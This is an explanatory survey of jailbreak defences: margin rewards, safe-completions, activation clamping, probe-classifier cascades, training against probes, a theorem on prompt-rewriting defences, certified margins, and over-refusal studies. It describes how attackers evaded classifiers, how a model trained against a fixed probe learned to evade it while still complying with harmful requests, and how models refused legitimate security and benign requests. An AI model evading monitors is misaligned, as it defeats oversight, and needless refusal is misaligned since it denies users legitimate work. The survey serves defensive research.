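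The number of completions from Qwen2.5-14B that the filter blocked rose from 33 to 305. But harmfulness after filtering also rose, from 0.14 to 0.27, and helpfulness fell from 2.77 to 2.52. More explicit harm was evidently not always easier to detect. One completion that passed the filter gave tips for cheating in an exam while warning that cheating is wrong.

The standard version of Boundary Guidance did not fail this way, perhaps because the models already tended to refuse harmful prompts, so the nearest extreme was usually the safe one. A model with weaker safety training might move toward the unsafe extreme instead. Ball and Haupt judged only outputs that passed the filter, so their results don't show how the trained models would behave without it.

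The experiment also had no held-out attack type. The test prompts came from the same mixture as the training prompts, so the results show only that the method works on new examples of familiar jailbreaks. They are stronger evidence for training a model and its filter together than for the claim that moving completions away from the threshold protects against new types of jailbreak.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

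A developer can also penalise harmful completions directly, without encouraging the blatant ones. OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They argue that ordinary refusal training teaches the model to judge the user's intent, and so makes it sensitive to wording. When they gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two differently worded requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks, it answered the one that sounded like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

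Safe-completion training begins with examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A serious violation of the written policy has s = 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. Under Boundary Guidance, the same completion could earn the full boundary term.

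As an invented example, suppose a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and a general answer with useful alternatives has h = 0.6. If both are completely safe, their rewards are 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer. But this reward does not necessarily keep completions away from the policy boundary. If extra detail raised h to 0.9 and lowered the safety score s to 0.8, the reward would rise to 0.72, and the model would learn to commit a minor violation because it was useful. Whether this happens depends on how steeply the safety score falls near the boundary.

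Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, one trained to refuse and one trained with safe-completions, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on malicious ones. Among completions the judge considered safe, its responses to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

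In a separate comparison, outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%.

The failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe completions from GPT-5's reasoning version posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in more than its safety training, but the controlled comparison showed a similar shift towards milder failures.

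A ranking of requests by failure rate would not reflect this improvement, because a slightly overdetailed answer and a complete set of dangerous instructions each count as one failure. Two models could have the same margins and attack success rates while one did much less harm when it failed. But Yuan and colleagues tested on users' prompts rather than a held-out family of jailbreaks, so they don't show that failures stay mild under a new attack.

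Their approach partly replaces the line between answering and refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes keeping that line and making refusals more helpful by steering the model towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Keeping activations inside a boundary

*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* by Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) describes a defence that acts on the model's activations rather than its completions. The boundary in this paper is the edge of the region of activations where the model still detects that a request is harmful. A successful jailbreak moves the request's activations out of this region, and the defence is designed to move them back.

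Gao and colleagues studied more than 30,000 prompts on Vicuna-7B, including seven types of jailbreak. They argue that earlier researchers disagreed about how jailbreaks work partly because their studies used only about 100 prompts of each type. A straight line could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in small samples, but in larger samples the two groups overlapped and the jailbreaks formed regions of their own. Derya and Sunar similarly found that the jailbreaks they measured were unlike both ordinary harmful prompts and ordinary harmless ones.

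To estimate where the boundary lies, Gao and colleagues shifted the activations of harmful prompts by increasing distances in random directions. Without a shift, the model resisted more than 99% of the prompts. Resistance fell as the distance grew, and it dropped sharply over a fairly narrow range, which they take as the boundary. This range was about 10 to 20 in the first layer and further out in deeper layers. The result is good evidence of a safety boundary only if the judge doesn't count nonsense, which large shifts can produce, as a successful attack.

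Activation Boundary Defense then limits how far each activation can be from its average. It replaces each value x with

x′ = μ + α tanh(β(x − μ)),

where μ is the average for that layer, and α and β are settings. The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, a value 0.2 above the average hardly changes. A value 4 above the average moves to 1.93 above it, and one 10 above moves to almost exactly 2. The change therefore falls mostly on unusual values. An automated search chooses the settings and which layers to alter, and it favoured the early and middle ones.

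The defence stopped more than 98% of jailbreaks on average in tests on harmful requests from a standard collection, and it reduced the model's general abilities by less than 2%. It also increased the share of jailbreak activations that lay within the region of harmful prompts from less than 40% to nearly all.

Limiting each value separately can still allow unusual combinations of ordinary values, which Derya and Sunar's distance measure would detect. An attacker who knew about the limits could look for such combinations. The boundary analysis also covers only one older model, so the distances may be quite different in other models.

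### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger check

A developer can also examine suspicious cases more carefully without changing the model. In a classifier cascade, a classifier that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version.

The earlier system, which Anthropic had introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked prompts and completions separately. Attackers got past it by spreading a request across harmless-looking text or disguising the answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. The newer system reads each completion together with its prompt. A linear probe on the guarded model's activations monitors every exchange. If its score exceeds a threshold, a separate language-model classifier examines the exchange, and the system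 combines their scores in log-odds:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

If the probe gives log-odds of 1 (a 73% probability of harm) and the classifier gives −3 (about 5%), the combined log-odds are −0.8 (31%). Assuming a cut-off of 50%, the classifier has turned a likely refusal into a likely pass.

Because an alarm from the probe leads only to another check, Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low. In a test on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system ran in the background without blocking anyone. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one in 110 of those escalated. The system used about one-fortieth as much compute as running a large classifier on every exchange.

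Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the cascade over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. No attack got such answers to all eight. The earlier system had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The cascade may well be more robust, but this comparison is weaker evidence than one might assume from the hours of testing. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an earlier version of the cascade, though only with considerable effort and automated tools.

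This cascade escalates every conversation that its first classifier, a probe, scores above a single threshold, including those it scores as almost certainly harmful. Ball and Haupt, however, describe it as escalating the conversations that the probe can't classify confidently. Google tested a cascade that escalates only the uncertain cases. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used two thresholds for a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. A prompt that scores below the lower threshold passes, one that scores above the upper threshold counts as an attack, and a language model classifies the rest.

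This design sent about 8% of prompts to the language model and made fewer errors than the language model alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. Sending many more prompts made the results worse, so the probe was apparently more reliable than the language model on the cases where the probe was confident. But the error bars were wide and overlapped for most of the settings the researchers compared.

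The two checks also missed different attacks. The probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, while the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed 8.7%. On a set of attacks disguised as stories, the probe did worse, missing 42% compared with Flash's 21%. Cunningham and colleagues similarly found that a probe's scores were less closely related to an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were to each other. A second check is most useful when cases near one classifier's threshold are far from the other's threshold.

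This kind of cascade depends on the prediction claim holding for the classifier. The language model can correct the probe's mistakes only when the probe's scores fall between the thresholds. If a new jailbreak makes the probe confident that a harmful prompt is safe, the prompt passes without the language model checking it.

Kramár and colleagues found that their probes could fail badly in conditions absent from their training data. One standard type of probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks within very long prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the miss rate on very long prompts to 1.3%, as the coverage explanation would predict. But a redesigned probe missed only 3% of these attacks without training on any long prompts, so closing a gap in coverage doesn't always require more data. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods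 still do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Whether training against a detector spoils it

These classifiers and probes are more useful if they still work after a developer trains the model against them. Such training could teach the model to pass the detector without changing its behaviour. A September 2026 paper, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, tested this on two models that readily complied with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed, and an early Mistral 7B.

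The researchers trained a probe to recognise harmful completions from the model's activations. They then had the model write new completions and trained it to lower the probe's scores on them. Each token adds max(0, 1 + z) to the loss, where z is the probe's score and a positive z means harmful. A token at z = 0.5 adds 1.5, one at −0.5 adds 0.5, and one at −1 or below adds nothing. The training therefore keeps pushing scores down after they cross the probe's boundary at 0, until they reach −1. A second loss limits changes to the model's answers on harmless prompts.

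If the probe stayed fixed, the model soon learned to evade it. The loss due to the probe fell to zero, but the model kept complying with harmful requests, and harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless completions had shifted in the same direction until both groups were well on the safe side of the original probe's boundary. A new probe could still separate them.

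The results were much better when the researchers updated the probe after each training step. Harmfulness fell considerably, and the models kept at least 95% of their performance on general ability tests. The models also became more resistant to optimised strings and prefilling, which were not used in training, though the researchers did not adapt these attacks to the defence. Removing the refusal direction changed the trained models' harmfulness by at most 0.07, whereas it raised the standard Llama 3's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76.

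However, the models rarely learned to refuse explicitly, doing so in at most 1% of their replies to harmful requests. Some replies changed the subject, as when the Llama model answered a request about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish". Many others, especially from Mistral, were broken text. These replies are safer than dangerous instructions, but a developer would not want to give them to users.

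After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to check whether harmfulness was still detectable. The probes ranked a harmful completion above a harmless one 88% of the time on the original Mistral model and 85 to 87% of the time on the trained versions. For Llama, the figure was 89% before training and 87 to 90% after. Training against a probe therefore doesn't have to destroy the information that new probes use to detect harmfulness.

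But a developer would need labelled examples to fit the updated probe, and should not rely on the original one. The updated probe's direction rotated by up to about 90° during training, so an original probe left in place as a monitor would probably have become much less reliable.

Ball and Haupt kept their classifier, Llama Guard, fixed during training and used it as the filter in their tests, so their models had a similar opportunity to exploit it. Llama Guard classifies text, though, so a shift in a model's activations would not evade it unless the model also wrote harmful text that looked safe. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, rated the systems' outputs as less harmful afterwards. This suggests that the models mostly did not learn to write such text in one pass through the training prompts. Longer training could change this, and Ball and Haupt leave open what would happen if a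 developer trained a model with one classifier and deployed it with another.

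## Limits on defending the boundary

All the defences described so far let some attacks through, and for one type this is unavoidable. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) studied wrappers, which are programs that rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. They proved that if a wrapper leaves safe prompts alone and treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave at least one prompt on the boundary unchanged.

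### The proof on a line

Suppose every prompt has a score for how badly the model behaves when it reads it. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold, so the safety boundary here is a line in the model's measured behaviour. To keep the picture simple, let the prompts be the points on a line from 0 to 1, let each prompt's score equal its position, and put the threshold at 0.5. The defence replaces the prompt at x with the prompt at D(x). Ideally, it would have three properties:

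- **Continuity:** similar prompts get similar rewrites, so D(x) never jumps as x moves along the line.
- **Utility preservation:** safe prompts stay as they are, so D(x) = x whenever x is below 0.5.
- **Completeness:** every rewritten prompt is safe, so D(x) is below 0.5 for every x.

Utility preservation means that D(0.4) = 0.4, D(0.49) = 0.49, D(0.4999) = 0.4999, and so on up to the threshold at 0.5. Because D is continuous, D(0.5) must also be 0.5. Sending 0.5 to 0.3, for example, would create a jump, since prompts just below 0.5 stay just below 0.5. The model therefore receives the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, and the defence is not complete because that prompt's score is not below the threshold.

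Any two of the three properties are compatible. A defence that changes nothing is continuous and preserves utility. One that sends every prompt to 0 is continuous and complete, but does not preserve utility. One that leaves prompts below 0.5 alone and sends all the others to 0 is complete and preserves utility, but is not continuous at 0.5.

The general theorem replaces the line with any space of prompts X that is connected (all in one piece) and Hausdorff (any two different points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap). Let f be a continuous score and τ the threshold, with some prompts scoring below τ and some above. Then no defence D can be continuous, leave every prompt with f(x) < τ unchanged, and make f(D(x)) < τ for every x. As on the line, because X is connected, at least one prompt z on the edge of the safe region scores exactly τ. D leaves the safe prompts arbitrarily close to z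 unchanged, so by continuity it must leave z unchanged too, and z still scores τ.

Letting the defence reword safe prompts doesn't avoid the problem. If rewording can change a safe prompt's score by at most 0.05, some boundary prompt still scores at least 0.45. Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, so the main doubt is whether real defences meet the assumptions.

### How large the gap is

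A single unchanged prompt may not matter much. On the line, a defence could leave every x up to 0.5 unchanged and send each higher x to 1 − x, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 1 becomes 0. This defence is continuous, preserves utility and fails only at 0.5. If a score of exactly 0.5 counted as safe, the defence would have all three properties.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore prove two stronger results under extra assumptions. Let d be the distance from a prompt x to the unchanged prompt z. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the defence stretches distances by at most a factor of K, then

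f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LKd.

In the example, L and K are both 1, so the defence can't move the prompt at 0.51 below 0.49. Prompts near z may become safe, but only by a small margin.

The other result concerns places where the score rises steeply. D(x) is at most Kd from z, so the defence moves x by at most (K + 1)d. If the score changes by at most ℓ per unit along that path, the defence lowers it by at most ℓ(K + 1)d. For Llama 3 8B, Bhatt and colleagues estimate that the score rises by about 5 per unit in the steepest direction, and they consider a hypothetical defence with ℓ = 1 and K = 1. A prompt 0.1 from z in the steepest direction would score about 1.0. The defence could lower that by at most 0.2, which leaves the prompt well above 0.5.

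But this result depends on the defence moving prompts in a direction in which the score changes slowly. If the defence moved them in the direction in which the score falls fastest, ℓ would be 5 and the result would not apply.

Their experiments have the same limitation. They mapped the behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo over 82 combinations of how indirect a request was and how much it appealed to authority, and 66 of these were unsafe. The first defence they tested changed nothing, so the prediction that all 66 would stay unsafe could not fail. Another moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that would have lowered their scores fastest. The theorem predicted that three combinations would remain unsafe, and all three did. But when they simulated a defence that could jump up to eight steps across the map, no unsafe combinations were left. This is consistent with the theorem, which only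 covers continuous defences.

### Whether real defences meet the assumptions

Real prompts are strings of separate tokens, with nothing between two neighbouring strings. Bhatt and colleagues reply that a continuous score can be fitted through any finite set of measurements, and that the theorem holds for every such fit. That is correct, but the unchanged point could then lie between real prompts and so not be a prompt that anyone could type.

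Their other reply does not rely on continuity. Suppose a defence for a finite set of prompts leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt s. The defence also leaves s unchanged, so u and s both become s. A complete defence therefore has to merge some prompts, and the model can't tell afterwards which one the user sent. The purpose of rewriting is to remove the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one, so this is hardly a defect. Bhatt and colleagues agree that such a defence works this way. In practice, a developer who wants to detect attacks has to examine the original prompt.

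A defence can also refuse outright, which is a jump that a continuous defence can't make. Bhatt and colleagues' introduction includes classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences with the structure they study, but their scope note excludes systems that reject prompts. It also excludes filters on completions, human review and changes to the model's training. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to most of the defences covered earlier, including margin-based rewards and safe-completions.

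Refusing outright also has a drawback, because a model can answer one prompt and refuse another that is almost identical. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that tests of over-refusal mostly score each prompt separately, so they can measure how often a model refuses harmless prompts but not whether a small change of wording turns an answer into a refusal.

Finally, a prompt that scores exactly τ may do little harm. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to set the threshold where the model still behaves benignly, for example by politely refusing. On their scale, GPT-5 Mini never scored above 0.50, so with a threshold of 0.5 it had no unsafe prompts and the theorem did not apply. With a threshold of 0.3, half of the 14 combinations they tested on it were unsafe. Whether the theorem describes a real danger depends on how much harm a prompt that scores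 τ does in practice.

### What a certified margin guarantees

Some researchers try to prove that no small change to an input will change a classifier's decision. An input has a certified margin if its score is further from the threshold than any permitted change could move it. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, calculates such margins for a state-space model, a type of network that reads text one token at a time and updates a running summary called its state.

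In the simplest version, the state after token t is

x_t = Ax_{t−1} + Bu_t,

where u_t is the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) and A and B are tables of learned weights. The attacker may change every number in every embedding by up to δ. Each step multiplies the uncertainty already in the state by at most ‖A‖, the largest row total in A when all weights count as positive, and then adds at most δ‖B‖. If ‖A‖ is below 1, the uncertainty can never exceed

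δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖).

If δ‖B‖ is 0.01 and ‖A‖ is 0.9, the uncertainty in the state is at most 0.1, however long the text. If ‖A‖ is 1.1, the bound reaches about 44 after 64 tokens, which is too loose to prove anything. A limit on the uncertainty in the state also limits the uncertainty in the final score. If a text scores 0.5 above the threshold and no permitted change can move the score by as much as 0.5, the decision is certified.

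Thapliyal tested this on a small classifier of toxic comments. With δ = 0.0001, training that kept ‖A‖ below 1 raised the share of correct decisions with a certificate from 41% to 59%. With δ = 0.001, it raised the share from 0.3% to 26%. But a δ of 0.0001 is smaller than the typical effect of dropping one letter from a word, so even the 59% have no guarantee against a typing error.

The jailbreak detector in the same paper is a larger, nonlinear network, and the proof does not cover it. Thapliyal acknowledges this but still presents certifiability as the detector's main contribution in the conclusion. In fixed tests, the detector caught every attack in six families, which were plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak template. That result is limited evidence that it works on new requests, because the training data included all 100 requests in a benchmark. The detector also caught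 517 of 520 requests from another collection, which is better evidence.

Adaptive attacks were far more successful. An attacker who could see only the detector's score reworded 30 plain harmful requests and got 93% past it, and one with access to its weights got 100% past it. Success means only that the detector passed the altered request, not that a model then gave a harmful answer. Neither attacker succeeded with requests inside role-play templates, perhaps because the signs of harm were spread over more of the text. Both attacks used short searches, so longer ones might have done better.

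The plain requests started with an average score of 3.681, well above the threshold of 0 beyond which a request counts as harmful. An attack limited to small shifts in the embeddings lowered the average only to 3.675, and no request crossed the threshold. But the same margin gave almost no protection against changes of wording.

A much simpler classifier, which took a weighted sum of the numbers in the average embedding, detected harmful requests at least as well. A weighted sum is easy to certify, although Thapliyal argues that this classifier can't offer a certificate. If each number changes by at most δ, the score changes by at most δ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That certificate wouldn't cover changes of wording either.

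Thapliyal's detector also wrongly flagged 55.7% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects such as security and medicine. Raising the threshold from 0 to 2.46 cut this to 1%, and the detector still caught 99% of the fixed attacks. But the higher threshold also reduces the average margin of the plain harmful requests from 3.7 to about 1.2, so an adaptive attacker would have a smaller margin to overcome. Testing with fixed attacks barely reveals this drawback.

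### Looking across many interactions

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that automated probing near classifier boundaries had defeated two deployed safeguards, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and that the resulting jailbreaks also worked on unseen questions. The institute concludes that improving the classifiers may not be enough, because such an attack is difficult to stop by judging one interaction at a time. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, as part of a layered defence.

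This changes what a developer can infer from a flagged prompt. Suppose a filter has a 0.05% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless exchange, independently of the others. Someone who has 100 harmless exchanges has about a 5% chance of triggering at least one flag, but only about a one in 50,000 chance of triggering three or more. Repeated flags are therefore much stronger evidence of an attack than a single one. Account bans work on this principle. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguard on accounts exempt from bans, and notes that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. Both companies have since developed measures against this particular attack.

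This kind of monitoring requires developers to keep records. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring that all traffic to its most capable models, including traffic from business customers, be kept for 30 days. Its reasons included defending against attacks that span many requests and finding false alarms. This reduces customers' privacy, although Anthropic has promised to log staff access and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

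Monitoring also has to work quickly. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) describes tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for Congress. In spring 2026, its investigators tested four chatbots. Within 12 hours of testing, each had given them information that could help plan an attack, though the chatbots refused some requests at first. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. The office did not compare the chatbots with ordinary internet searches, so the tests don't show how much the chatbots would add to what an attacker could already find.

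The calculation above assumes that false alarms are independent, which is least true for people whose work often involves requests near the safety boundary. A malware analyst may trigger a filter several times a day for legitimate reasons, and a system that counts flags would have trouble distinguishing the analyst from an attacker.

### Who pays for a wider safety margin

A developer can make attacks harder by blocking more of the cases near the boundary, but this also blocks harmless requests there. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The system passed blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, so users were still affected, but less than they would have been by refusals.

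In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Students, healthcare professionals, and people asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most. Researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design still get the weaker model, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional drug development. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but it gives no figures for resistance to jailbreaks before and after the change. It is therefore unclear how much protection, if any, the old classifier's extra blocking provided.

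AI researchers face similar problems. After Anthropic decided to make Fable 5's safeguards against certain AI development work visible to users, it told Fortune (2026) that people might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Over-refusal varies widely between models. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that resemble them. The table shows results for five of the models.

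| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that drew an unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it answers harmful ones was −0.03, so one rate barely helps predict the other. Qwen did well on both and Airavata did badly on both. A model that is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones can make fewer mistakes of each kind. But for any one model or classifier, moving the threshold still reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other, as it did for Thapliyal's detector. The harmful prompts came from standard collections, not jailbreak attacks, so Qwen's 0.16% doesn't show that it resists jailbreaks.

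Models also refuse harmless prompts about some groups more often than others. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts mentioning Jewish people and 11.52% of those mentioning Latino people. In one example, Llama 3 8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that the reply might seem discriminatory. Heavy caution about some groups did not guarantee safe replies about others. Airavata gave unsafe replies to 8.99% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group on any model.

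In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 legitimate requests that students had made while defending live computer systems in a supervised cybersecurity competition. The models refused 12.2% of them overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The refusal rate was 43.8% for requests to make systems harder to attack and 34.3% for requests to analyse malware, while no model refused to help analyse logs. These models date from 2024, and Campbell and colleagues counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, so the figures may overstate how often current models decline such work.

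The refusals clustered among requests with similar meanings. On average, the models refused 32.7% of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused request, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered one. One defender could therefore get many refusals in a row while another got none.

The models refused more often when students said they were authorised or on the defending team. They refused 21.8% of these requests and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove these statements, the group's refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to treat such claims as a sign of an attack because attackers make them too. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an automated security agent may leave the task undone. Attackers can avoid many of these refusals by choosing models without safety training.

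Developers can block fewer legitimate requests by verifying who is asking instead of relying on what they write in the prompt. Anthropic lets security professionals apply for access with less blocking, while its classifiers may still interrupt malware analysis by everyone else. Students and independent researchers may find it harder to prove their credentials, and they would then still face the full safety margin.
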